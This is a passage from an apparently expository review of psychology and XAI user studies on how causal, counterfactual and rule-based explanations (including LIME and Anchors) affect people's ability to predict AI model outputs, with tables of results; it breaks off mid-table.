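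These results do not establish that mechanistic explanations do little for generalization. "Because of the XP2 gene" names part of a mechanism without describing how it works, so it is closer to "because he drank 7 units" than to the app's formula. Lombrozo and Gwynne also suggest that participants may have understood butterflies better than fictional genes. The questions had no correct answers, so the ratings show which way people generalized, not how well.

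The result for functional explanations is relevant to overseers because people seem to like such explanations. When a why-question allowed either type of answer, 193 of the 252 people gave a functional explanation and 91 gave a mechanistic one (some gave both). Somebody who explains an AI model by its purpose may expect it to do whatever serves that purpose. An overseer who thought of the pneumonia model as a way to find patients in danger would have predicted high risk scores for people with asthma, but the model gave them low ones.

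The explanations people read can also affect how they explain the next case. After reading two mechanistic examples, participants gave an average of 1.00 mechanistic explanations for two new items, compared with 0.68 after functional examples. The researchers found no sign that this effect was weaker when the examples were living things and the new items were artifacts, or the reverse. Overseers who read many explanations of one type might therefore start to think about the model in those terms, even in cases without an explanation.

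### Causes that hold in different conditions

Philosophers rank explanations partly by how widely they hold, and other people seem to share the preference. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked 182 people to imagine that they were scientists on another planet. In one scenario, they studied whether eating yona plants gives lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas. The strength of a causal relationship like this is commonly measured by a difference in proportions:

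ΔP = proportion sore among those that ate yonas − proportion sore among those that did not

Participants first saw results from an experiment in which ΔP was about 0.4, then results from a larger experiment, split by whether the zelmos had drunk salty or fresh water. In the stable version, the effect was about the same in the two groups (0.36 and 0.38, for example). In the unstable version, it was 0.83 with salty water and 0.01 with fresh water, an average of 0.42.

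In the unstable version, people were much less willing to agree that yonas cause sore antennas, although the average effect was no smaller. The same was true of claims about a single zelmo when nobody knew which water it had drunk. Participants had evidently understood the role of the water. Asked whether zelmos given yonas and salty water would still have become sore without the salty water, they gave an average agreement rating of 5.48 on a 7-point scale in the stable version and 3.41 in the unstable one.

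A second experiment, with 393 people, tested whether people were just penalizing a claim that was false of half the zelmos. The condition under which yonas had an effect applied to 30, 50 or 70 percent of the population, and the penalty for instability did not depend reliably on this percentage. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* reports similar findings from a separate set of experiments.

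Instability also affected what people said they would do. In a third experiment, 201 people read that a folate supplement had doubled average bone density. One version attributed the increase to an effect on carriers of each of two gene variants, while the unstable version attributed it to an effect on carriers of only one. The participants didn't know which variant they had, and the researchers designed the two versions so that the expected benefit was the same. People who read the unstable version were about 0.4 standard deviations less inclined to consider taking folate, but they were not detectably less interested in a free brochure or a clinical trial. The researchers excluded another 119 people who failed memory questions, so these results describe fairly careful readers.

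This preference could protect an overseer from relying on a fragile explanation, but only if someone has shown that it is fragile. In the zelmo experiments, participants saw the two groups side by side, with a note about whether the patterns differed. An overseer who had seen the drink-driving app used only on men of about 75 kg would have no such comparison across weights, so the rule about 6 units would look stable.

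It would help if explanations stated the conditions in which they hold. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, distinguish a causal generalization's breadth, the range of conditions in which it holds, from its guidance, how well it lets people judge whether it will hold in a given case. "For zelmos that drink salty water, yonas cause sore antennas" holds in no more conditions than the same claim without the qualification, but it gives better guidance. An overseer may well need guidance more than breadth. For example, someone who knows that a formula predicts an app's output only up to 100 kg can use the formula up to that weight and test the app directly above it. However, the participants judged only claims without stated conditions, so we can't tell from these experiments how much stating a condition would improve people's predictions.

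### One situation or two

Counterfactual explanations may lead people to think about a case differently from the start. Ruth Byrne, one of the psychologists who ran the drink-driving study, developed the dual-possibility theory. Its premise is that people reason by imagining situations in which a statement is true. Working memory is limited, so they imagine as few as they can.

A reader can understand "John was over because he drank 7 units" by imagining one situation, in which John drinks 7 units and is over the limit. For "had he drunk 5, he would have been under", the reader imagines John drinking 5 units and being under, but also keeps in mind that he actually drank 7 and was over, because "had he" implies that he didn't drink 5. By comparing the two situations, the reader can see that the number of drinks made the difference and infer that the output changes somewhere between 5 and 7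 units.

Readers of the because-statement can also imagine an alternative if they make the effort, but they would still have to guess how many drinks would have kept John under the limit. The counterfactual should therefore give people more information for predicting the app's output for other amounts. It should also take more effort to process, because readers have to keep track of two situations.

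Byrne and her collaborators found that, when told that B did not happen, people more often conclude that A did not happen from "if A had happened, B would have happened" than from "if A happened, then B happened". This supports the theory's claim that counterfactuals bring two situations to mind. It is not evidence that counterfactual explanations lead to better predictions than because-statements, a comparison Byrne and others have tested with AI decisions. The theory also covers only how people represent the case in front of them, not what they expect of other cases.

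### Overestimated understanding

People often think they understand how things work better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote a causal, step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

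People rated their understanding of something lower after they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in children and experts.

In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. Explaining how a zipper works, for instance, lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. This challenges the usual interpretation, which is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a zipper when they try to explain one. Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in knowledge of snow, so at least part of the fall must come from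 something more general, such as a loss of confidence or a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. If an overseer became less confident after trying to explain a model, that alone would not show which parts of the model they had misunderstood.

Another possible source of the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation from either for a deep one. Overseers who receive explanations are particularly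 at risk, because they may never have to produce one themselves and find out how little they can explain.

Still, the illusion concerns how well people think they can explain something, and a person who can't explain how a zipper works knows what will happen when they pull the tab. Not knowing the mechanism starts to matter when the zipper jams. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day may be able to predict its answers to ordinary requests, and may therefore be too confident about what it will do with unusual ones.

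## Experiments comparing causal, contrastive and rule-based explanations

People who have read dozens of explanations of an app's decisions may feel that they understand the app but still be unable to predict its next decision. To measure prediction separately from people's impressions, researchers give groups different explanations of the same decisions, ask everyone to predict the model's output in new cases, and ask how satisfying or helpful the explanations were. The model is usually a formula, a small set of rules or a simulation, so the experimenters know what it would output for any input.

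### Counterfactuals and because-statements

In one of these experiments, Warren and colleagues tested the drink-driving app with 127 people recruited online. In the training phase, participants read the details of 40 people, one at a time, and judged whether each was over or under the limit. After each judgment, they saw the app's answer and one more sentence about it. The practice case was Sarah, who weighed 64 kg and had drunk 4 units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The counterfactual group (41 people) read that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group (43) read that she was over the limit because she drank 4 units. The control group (43) read only that she was over the limit.

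In the test phase, all participants judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations. They always answered a case before reading anything about the app's decision on it, so no explanation could reveal the answer to the case it explained.

Over the 80 cases in both phases, accuracy was 0.636 in the counterfactual group, 0.614 in the causal group and 0.590 in the control group. The simulatability gain was 4.6 points for counterfactual explanations (0.11 normalized) and 2.4 points for causal ones (0.06 normalized). All three groups did poorly, since random guessing would have scored 0.5. One reason is that Warren and colleagues picked only cases in which changing a single feature would reverse the app's decision, which removed some of the easy ones.

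The counterfactual group differed from the control group by a statistically reliable amount, but the causal group did not differ reliably from either. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 standard deviations, but the reported means and spread imply about 0.57, usually considered a medium effect. A separate test found a reliable trend across the items, with the counterfactual group first, the causal group second and the control group last, but the difference between the counterfactual and control groups could produce such a trend by itself.

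The experiment had too few people to establish that counterfactuals and because-statements are equally useful. The difference between them was 2.2 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment would need roughly 230 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, and this one had about 42.

The counterfactual group also received more information. The statement that Sarah drank 4 units repeats a number from the table of her details and identifies it as the one that mattered. The counterfactual adds the app's output for a second person, identical to Sarah except that she drank 3 units. By the end of training, the counterfactual group had in effect seen the app's output for 80 people, while the other groups had seen it for 40. Researchers could test whether the "if" form itself helps by showing a control group the same extra 40 people as ordinary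 examples.

It is also unclear how much participants learned from the explanations. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the counterfactual group's lead grew from training to the test phase, and concluded that counterfactuals had improved accuracy in both phases without any transfer from one to the other. Learning from the explanations should have widened the lead, because participants had read none when training began.

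Participants' ratings of the explanations followed a different order from their accuracy. They rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "From the explanation, I understand how the app works", for a maximum score of 40. The average score was 27.8 for the counterfactual group, 25.9 for the control group, which read only a bare statement of the result, and 22.8 for the causal group, which read because-statements. Trust ratings followed the same order. On both scales, only the difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was reliable. Someone choosing explanations by these averages would choose the bare statement over the because-statement, even though the causal group may have predicted the app slightly better than the control group.

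### Features with two values and features with many

Warren and colleagues also compared categorical and continuous features. Gender and stomach fullness were categorical, with two values each in the app. The researchers treated the numerical features, which were units, weight and drinking time, as continuous. Participants were most accurate on questions about gender. Between the training and test phases, they improved on gender and stomach fullness but not on the numerical features, whichever explanations they had read.

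The number of values may explain this better than the type of feature. The materials contained 60 different drinking times and 36 weights, and Warren and colleagues found that accuracy in the test phase tended to be lower for features with more values. A categorical feature with 60 values, such as a person's country of birth, might be just as hard to learn as drinking time.

The researchers' choice of cases suggests another reason. In the test phase, the screen told participants which feature to consider. For gender, the researchers had selected people whose result would flip if their gender changed. The app gives a woman a higher score than a man with otherwise identical details, so every woman in these cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, in the stomach cases, everyone with an empty stomach must have been over the limit and everyone with a full one under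 it. A participant who noticed this could have answered 16 of the 40 test questions from the person's gender or stomach fullness alone. This wouldn't work for drinking time, because a person who drank for two hours could be on either side of the limit.

Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers this experiment and two follow-ups, with 136 and 211 participants. Overall, it concludes that counterfactuals improve people's understanding of an AI's decisions slightly more than causal explanations do, and that people prefer counterfactuals. The advantage of categorical features also persisted, and is the subject of a journal paper by Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024), *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*.

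The practical suggestion from this work is to explain decisions with categorical features where possible. In *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane proposed a way to generate counterfactual explanations of this kind automatically. For example, a rejected borrower might be told that the bank would have approved the loan if their credit score had been good instead of bad, rather than 4.6 instead of 3.4. The simpler version is easier to remember, but an overseer predicting the decision for a score of 4.1 would also need to know which scores count as good.

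### The same app in a familiar and an unfamiliar field

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, measured how much people's knowledge of alcohol helps them predict the drink-driving app's decisions by renaming the features in the same cases. Units of alcohol became pH, body weight became an occupational exposure limit, and an empty or full stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50. The app now seemed to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle, but it used the same calculation.

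In the first experiment, 177 people read about 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. Half the participants saw the drink-driving version and half saw the chemical one. Within each version, some read counterfactuals and others read because-statements. Everyone then predicted the app's decision on 16 new cases.

Participants got 66 percent of the predictions right in the drink-driving version and 56 percent in the chemical one. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy in either version, but people rated the counterfactuals as clearly more helpful. Warren and colleagues had also found a gap between ratings and accuracy, but they asked for ratings only at the end of their experiment, so the ratings could have reflected a vague overall impression. Celar and Byrne found the same gap when people judged each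 explanation as they read it.

These counterfactuals were less specific than the ones about Sarah. For instance, participants read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, while the matching because-statement was that she was under because she drank few units. Readers can learn from either statement that more alcohol pushes the result towards "over", and neither adds a number to those in the table. If the extra information in Warren and colleagues' counterfactuals was what helped, counterfactuals should help less here. But Warren and colleagues' two explanation groups did not differ reliably either, so there may be no difference to explain.

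The 10-point difference between the two versions is larger than any effect of explanations in these experiments. Both versions used the same cases and calculation, so the difference came entirely from what people already knew. Celar and Byrne had no group without explanations, so their experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helped, or whether because-statements helped more in the familiar field, as Hempel and Oppenheim's account would suggest.

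### Deciding for oneself

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked people to make a personal decision instead of a prediction. After seeing the same 16 explained cases, 173 new participants imagined that the details on the screen were their own and chose whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time, people who had read counterfactuals were more accurate than people who had read because-statements. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals help more with people's own decisions because people naturally think about what might have happened when they plan what to do next.

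However, the advantage varied across cases. Counterfactuals did better by more than 5 points on eight of the 16 cases, and because-statements did better by that margin on six. People who had read counterfactuals were about 15 points more accurate on cases that were under the limit or safe, while those who had read because-statements were about 8 points more accurate on cases that were over the limit or unsafe.

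Celar and Byrne attribute this to people responding most to explanations that mention the bad outcome. For someone under the limit, that is "he would have been over the limit if...", and for someone over it, "he was over the limit because...".

But if the counterfactual readers were right more often about safe cases and wrong more often about unsafe ones, they were simply saying "I would drive" more often in both. The groups differed mostly in their willingness to drive, and much less in their ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. An overseer who approves a model's decisions would want to know which of these an explanation changes, because one who responded to counterfactuals as these participants did would approve more of the decisions that deserve approval and also more of those that don't.

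Deciding whether it is safe to drive also differs from predicting the app's output. Some participants may have known that the app would put them under the limit and still declined to drive. Celar and Byrne tried to reduce this problem by excluding 49 people with strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink.

### An app that gets everything wrong

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. For example, participants might read that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. They again saw 16 such cases before the test. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the app's decisions, and in the other, 186 people made their own decisions.

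People correctly predicted only 42 percent of the app's outputs in the drink-driving version, which is worse than guessing, and 52 percent in the chemical version. Their predictions were equally poor with counterfactuals and because-statements, and this time neither seemed more helpful. Participants rated the explanations in the drink-driving version as much less helpful than those in the chemical version, so they had evidently noticed that something was wrong. Yet most of them kept predicting the outputs they would expect from a sensible app. They were also more confident in the drink-driving version, where they did worse. Celar and Byrne think people were confident in their own knowledge of drinking, not in their understanding of the app.

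Together, the first and third experiments give a rough estimate of how much people learned from the 16 explained cases. Someone who ignored those cases and used common sense to match the normal app 66 percent of the time would match the reversed app 34 percent of the time, for an average of 50. The actual average was 54 percent for both the drink-driving version (66 normal, 42 reversed) and the chemical version (56 normal, 52 reversed). By this estimate, the cases and their explanations added about 4 points in each field, and the rest came from prior knowledge. The figure is only approximate, since the two experiments used different people and a reversed app may be harder to learn because it conflicts with what they believe.

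Celar and Byrne acknowledge that a model that reverses every decision would never reach the market. But a real model can depart from common sense on one kind of input, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. These results suggest that people may not expect such an odd relationship next time, even after a few explanations have stated it outright.

People can also mistake an explanation of a model for information about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group read that an AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. Another group also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The people who read the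 counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom acquire these things. They did not think the factors were better predictors of salary than the first group did, so the explanations seem to have changed specifically their beliefs about causes.

In a second experiment, reminding people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. Tešić and Hahn did not test because-statements, which might mislead people in the same way. An overseer who reads that a patient would have had a lower risk score with asthma needs to remember that this describes the score and doesn't show that asthma lowers the patient's actual risk.

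### Why, why not, what if and how to

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to four kinds of question. A "why" answer explains what produced the output, and a "why not" answer, which is contrastive, explains why some other output did not occur. A "what if" answer, which is counterfactual, describes what the system would do with different inputs, and a "how to" answer describes what would bring about a particular output. The system was abstract, with inputs called A, B and C and outputs called a and b, so participants could not rely on common sense. Before the test, they went through a series of examples with explanations.

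Later researchers disagree about what this study showed. According to Warren and colleagues, all four kinds of explanation improved people's performance on prediction and diagnosis compared with no explanation, and "what if" answers were not appreciably better than the rest. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write that people who received "what if" answers performed no differently from those who received no explanation. The same researchers' *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) reports in more detail that counterfactual-style answers gave people some understanding of the system's rules, but only "why" answers consistently improved their results, including how well they felt they understood. The original study's title mentions "why" and "why not" as the explanations that helped, which fits Kuhl and colleagues' reading better. In all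 three accounts, counterfactuals had no advantage over a plain causal answer.

Because-statements helped little in the drink-driving experiments, and the difference may be due to the system being explained. When a system has three unnamed inputs, learning which one produced the output is a large part of learning the rule. The drink-driving system has five familiar inputs that all matter, so a reader who learns that Sarah was over the limit because of her 4 units still has to work out how the units trade off against her weight, the time and the food in her stomach.

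### Rules

A general rule should avoid this weakness because it covers many cases. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested rules with a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. One group received contrastive rules, which explain in if-then form why the app recommended one dose rather than another. Another group received contrastive examples, and a control group received no explanation.

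According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people who read the rules were better at identifying the feature that determined the app's advice, and felt they understood the app better. But neither the rules nor the examples helped people predict the app's advice more accurately, and all the groups tended to follow the advice when it was wrong. Kuhl and colleagues report that the study found no correlation between how understandable people thought the app was and any objective measure of their performance.

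A person can know which feature mattered and still not know what the model will do. To predict the model's choice of dose, they have to remember the rule, notice whether it applies to the new case, and know what the model does when it doesn't, because a rule that explains one decision may not cover the next. An overseer who checks people's understanding of an explanation by asking which feature was decisive is therefore testing something easier than prediction.

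Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) removed the burden on memory by leaving the rules in front of people while they answered. The explanations in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* were decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that together determine the system's recommendation. Participants could in principle work out every answer from the rules, as they could with the drink-driving formula. They were quick and accurate at saying what the system would recommend for a given input, and found this fairly easy. They were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder, when they had to say whether the recommendation would change if one feature changed.

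Both kinds of question used the same rules, so people must have made the extra errors in applying the rules rather than because they lacked information, perhaps because they had to work out two outputs and compare them. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke's 2020 study of sales forecasts, participants were also less accurate when they had to propose a change that would alter a forecast than when they had to predict an outcome from the features. A low score in counterfactual simulation may therefore reflect a hard question as well as a poor explanation, so scores from the two kinds of test are not interchangeable.

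Lage and colleagues also varied the complexity of the rules. More complex rules took people longer and felt more difficult, but had little effect on accuracy. As in the drink-driving experiments, people's feelings about an explanation were a poor guide to how well they used it, but in a different way, since here they found the complex rules harder and used them almost as well. The extra time would still matter to an overseer with hundreds of decisions to check, who might start to make mistakes or skip the rules altogether.

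### Which counterfactual to show

A decision usually has many possible counterfactual explanations. The drink-driving app could show Sarah a case with fewer drinks, more body weight, a longer evening or some combination of these. Algorithms choose among the possible counterfactuals with a mathematical criterion. The original approach looks for the smallest change to the input that gives the desired output, and Kuhl and colleagues call the result the closest counterfactual. It may describe an input that would never occur in practice, such as a person who weighs 300 kg, so some newer methods also require counterfactuals to be plausible. One way to do this is to choose them from the model's training data.

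Kuhl and colleagues tested both kinds with a game in which people look after a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a small decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. The amount of one plant mattered only if the player also chose suitable amounts of certain other plants, and some plants had no effect. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual choice that would have worked better.

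In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl and colleagues used another version of the game to compare counterfactuals with no explanation. They recruited 45 people for each of two experiments. Growth depended on three plants in the first experiment, but players without counterfactuals learned so little that the researchers simplified the rule to two plants for the second. Overall, players who received counterfactuals did better and found their feedback more usable.

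This is weaker evidence about prediction than it may seem, because each counterfactual described a better diet and a player could have grown the pack by copying it. Copying would not help with prediction, where people must say what the model will do with inputs that somebody else has chosen.

The comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals avoids part of this problem, since players in both groups received better diets that they could copy. Among the 74 players whose data Kuhl and colleagues analysed, those who received the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end, with reliable differences in the last two rounds. The researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to work better, because examples from the training data might give people a more accurate picture of that data.

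Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility can't help people who don't know what is normal for an alien, and that larger changes are harder to process. A related reason follows from Peter Lipton's difference condition. A small change tends to involve few features, so a reader can tell which one mattered, whereas a plausible counterfactual may change four plants at once, including some that have no effect on the pack.

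The two groups gave their explanations almost identical helpfulness ratings, 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. They were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. The players with the closest counterfactuals were not reliably better than chance at this, even though they had the larger packs, so their success at the game apparently did not depend on knowledge they could state. What they learned might still help them predict the model's behavior on diets similar to those they had tried, but probably not on very different ones.

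A counterfactual can also cover a range of values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model on loan data and showed its rejections to 252 people. Some participants saw counterfactuals with a single value, such as an income of $1,000 at which the model would have approved the loan. Others saw a range, such as any income between $1,000 and $1,500. The method used to generate the ranges guarantees approval everywhere inside them. Participants answered twelve questions about the loan decisions.

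People who read the ranges answered more accurately, felt that they understood more, and were more confident. Understanding did not depend on whether the explanations appeared as numbers, sentences or pictures. Unlike in the drink-driving experiments, how much people felt they understood was a reliable guide to how well they did.

A counterfactual with a range is close to a rule, such as "if the applicant's income is between these two values and nothing else changes, the model will approve the loan." This experiment is therefore the closest here to a direct comparison between a rule and a single counterfactual. The rule worked better, probably because a range covers every case inside it instead of just one and shows the reader where the guarantee ends. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite a loan experiment by Bove and others in which several single-value counterfactuals worked better than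 one. Both results fit the idea that the number of new cases an explanation covers matters more than whether it is worded as an "if" or a "because" statement.

### How large the effects are, and how far they reach

In the experiments where people predicted what the drink-driving app would do, the best explanation raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and people still got more than a third of the cases wrong. The larger benefits came from designs that made the task easier in other ways, either by leaving a complete set of rules on the screen or by giving people a range that contained the answer.

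The test cases also seldom differed much from the training cases. Warren and colleagues drew 80 cases from one collection of 2,000 and randomly divided them into training and test sets. Celar and Byrne drew both of their sets from cases close to the legal limit. No participant learned about the app from people of ordinary weight and then had to predict its output for a man of 140 kg. The results therefore show how explanations affect prediction on cases similar to those participants had already seen, where the philosophical theories suggest the kind of explanation should matter least.

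| Study | Explanations compared | Test | Effect on accuracy | Effect on feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, 127 people | Counterfactual, because-statement, none | Judge new people as the app would | 0.636, 0.614 and 0.590; only counterfactual and none differ reliably | Counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted than because-statements |
| Celar and Byrne, 177 people | Counterfactual, because-statement | Predict the app | No reliable difference | Counterfactuals more helpful |
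| Celar and Byrne, 173 people | Counterfactual, because-statement | Make one's own decision | Counterfactuals better overall, worse on unsafe cases | Counterfactuals slightly more helpful, not reliably |
| Celar and Byrne, 184 and 186 people | Counterfactual, because-statement, both for a reversed app | Predict the app, or make one's own decision | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
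| Lim and colleagues | Why, why not, what if, how to, none | Predict and diagnose an abstract system | "Why" helped; accounts differ on "what if" | "Why" raised felt understanding |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Contrastive rules, contrastive examples, none | Predict insulin advice | No improvement | Rules raised felt understanding |
| Lage and colleagues | Simpler and more complex rule sets | Forward and counterfactual questions | Little effect of complexity; counterfactual questions harder | Complex rules felt more difficult |
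| Kuhl and colleagues, 90 people recruited | Counterfactual, none | Choose good inputs | Counterfactuals better | Counterfactuals more usable |
| Kuhl and colleagues, 74 people | Closest and plausible counterfactuals | Choose good inputs | Closest better in the last rounds | No reliable difference |
| VanNostrand and colleagues, 252 people | Counterfactuals with one value or a range | Answer questions about loan decisions | Ranges better | Ranges raised felt understanding and confidence |

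## Experiments on predicting trained classifiers

When the model is a formula, experimenters can write a true explanation of every decision themselves. They can't do this for a neural network that learned its behavior from data, so they use algorithms to produce the explanations. These explanations may be wrong about the model or too hard to use. The target models in these experiments are mostly classifiers of short texts, personal records or photographs, and all are far smaller than current language models.

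### LIME: a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single output of any classifier with a feature attribution. The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internals. To explain why a classifier called a film review positive, it goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed.
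2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "positive".
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model that uses only a few words to these probabilities, counting the copies with large weights most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of removing words.

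Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "This movie is not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.4 without "bad", 0.1 without "not", and 0.6 without either. If these four versions have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the best linear fit is

probability ≈ 0.16 + 0.47 × (not) + 0.17 × (bad)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The fit is reasonable for the original sentence, at about 0.8 instead of 0.9. It is worse when only "bad" remains, at about 0.3 instead of 0.1. A reader who took "not" for a positive word would also expect the classifier to like "This movie is not very good". LIME aims to match the classifier only near the input it explains, and the explanation doesn't state how far "near" extends.

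In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helped people judge and improve models, but not whether it helped them predict outputs. For one test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards. The students had therefore learned something general about the classifier from explanations of ten photographs.

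### Anchors: a rule that keeps the output the same

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a rule-based explanation to deal with LIME's unclear range. An anchor is a condition on the input under which the classifier almost always gives the same output, whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe it, and the algorithm estimates both by altering the original input at random:

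precision = share of the altered inputs meeting the condition that get the original output

coverage = share of all altered inputs that meet the condition

Suppose the algorithm makes 1,000 variants of "This movie is not bad" by swapping words for similar ones, and gets these invented results:

| Condition | Variants that meet it | Of these, classified positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
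| contains "not" | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| contains "bad" | 500 | 270 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| contains "not" and "bad" | 250 | 245 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, so only the last condition qualifies. The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each feature, keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends those. It samples more variants when there are too few to determine which candidates are more precise or whether one has reached 0.95. If several rules qualify, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

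Unlike a LIME explanation, an anchor lets readers see whether it applies to a new sentence. But its precision is measured only on the kind of variants the algorithm generates, so it may not hold under distribution shift. An anchor also gives no information about inputs that don't meet its condition, which can be the vast majority. With models of income, rearrest and loan repayment, the average anchor applied to between 1 and 29 percent of test cases. For inputs close to the point where the model's output changes, anchors have many conditions and apply to few other inputs. When a model gave one man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor listed nine of his twelve attributes.

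### Fewer predictions, and fewer wrong ones

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw ten of a model's outputs without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people. They were to answer only if very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The researchers measured the share of cases each student answered and the share of those answers that were right. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all cases the students predicted correctly.

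| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Income: right overall | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: right when answered | Rearrest: right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 83% | 53% |
| One LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 55% | 98% | 54% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 25% | 98% | 24% |
| Two LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% | 63% | 73% | 46% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% | 45% | 96% | 43% |

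Students with anchors were rarely wrong, mainly because they answered less often. They did not get more cases right overall than students with LIME, and on the income model they got fewer. Anchors are useful to an overseer who can run the model when unsure, since that person mostly needs to recognize when they are unsure. Anchors are less useful to someone who has to approve a model for thousands of cases in advance.

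LIME sometimes made the students overconfident. In another part of the study, they predicted how a model would answer questions about a photograph. For one photograph, students who had seen a LIME explanation made predictions for 72 percent of the questions, up from 40 percent without explanations, but the share of those predictions that were right fell from 62 to 58 percent. With an anchor, they made predictions for 32 percent and got 93 percent of those right. A short rule could capture some of the model's odd behavior. For one image in the paper, the anchor is the word "What", because the model answers "dog" to almost any question that starts with it, including one about the floor.

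### Five methods without the option to abstain

Hase and Bansal required people to predict every case, partly so that very narrow explanations would not have an advantage. Their experiment is also one of the few to compare several kinds of explanation of the same trained classifiers. Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested a "decision boundary" method, which creates a counterfactual by editing the input step by step until the output flips. A fourth method, "prototype", shows the reader a similar known example and the features that make it similar. The prototype explanations came from a separate network that classifies inputs by their nearest prototype, so people who read them were predicting a slightly different model. The fifth, "composite", combined the other four.

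The classifiers were neural networks that predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, or whether a person in census data earned over $50,000. 32 undergraduates completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses, so each combination of explanation method and data type had only about four tests.

In both the forward and the counterfactual test, participants made each prediction twice, once before and once after reading explanations. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without being able to look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the output, so knowing the original output did not help participants predict the new one.

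The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both types of data.

| Method | Kind of explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Feature attribution | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | Rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
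| Decision boundary | Counterfactual | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
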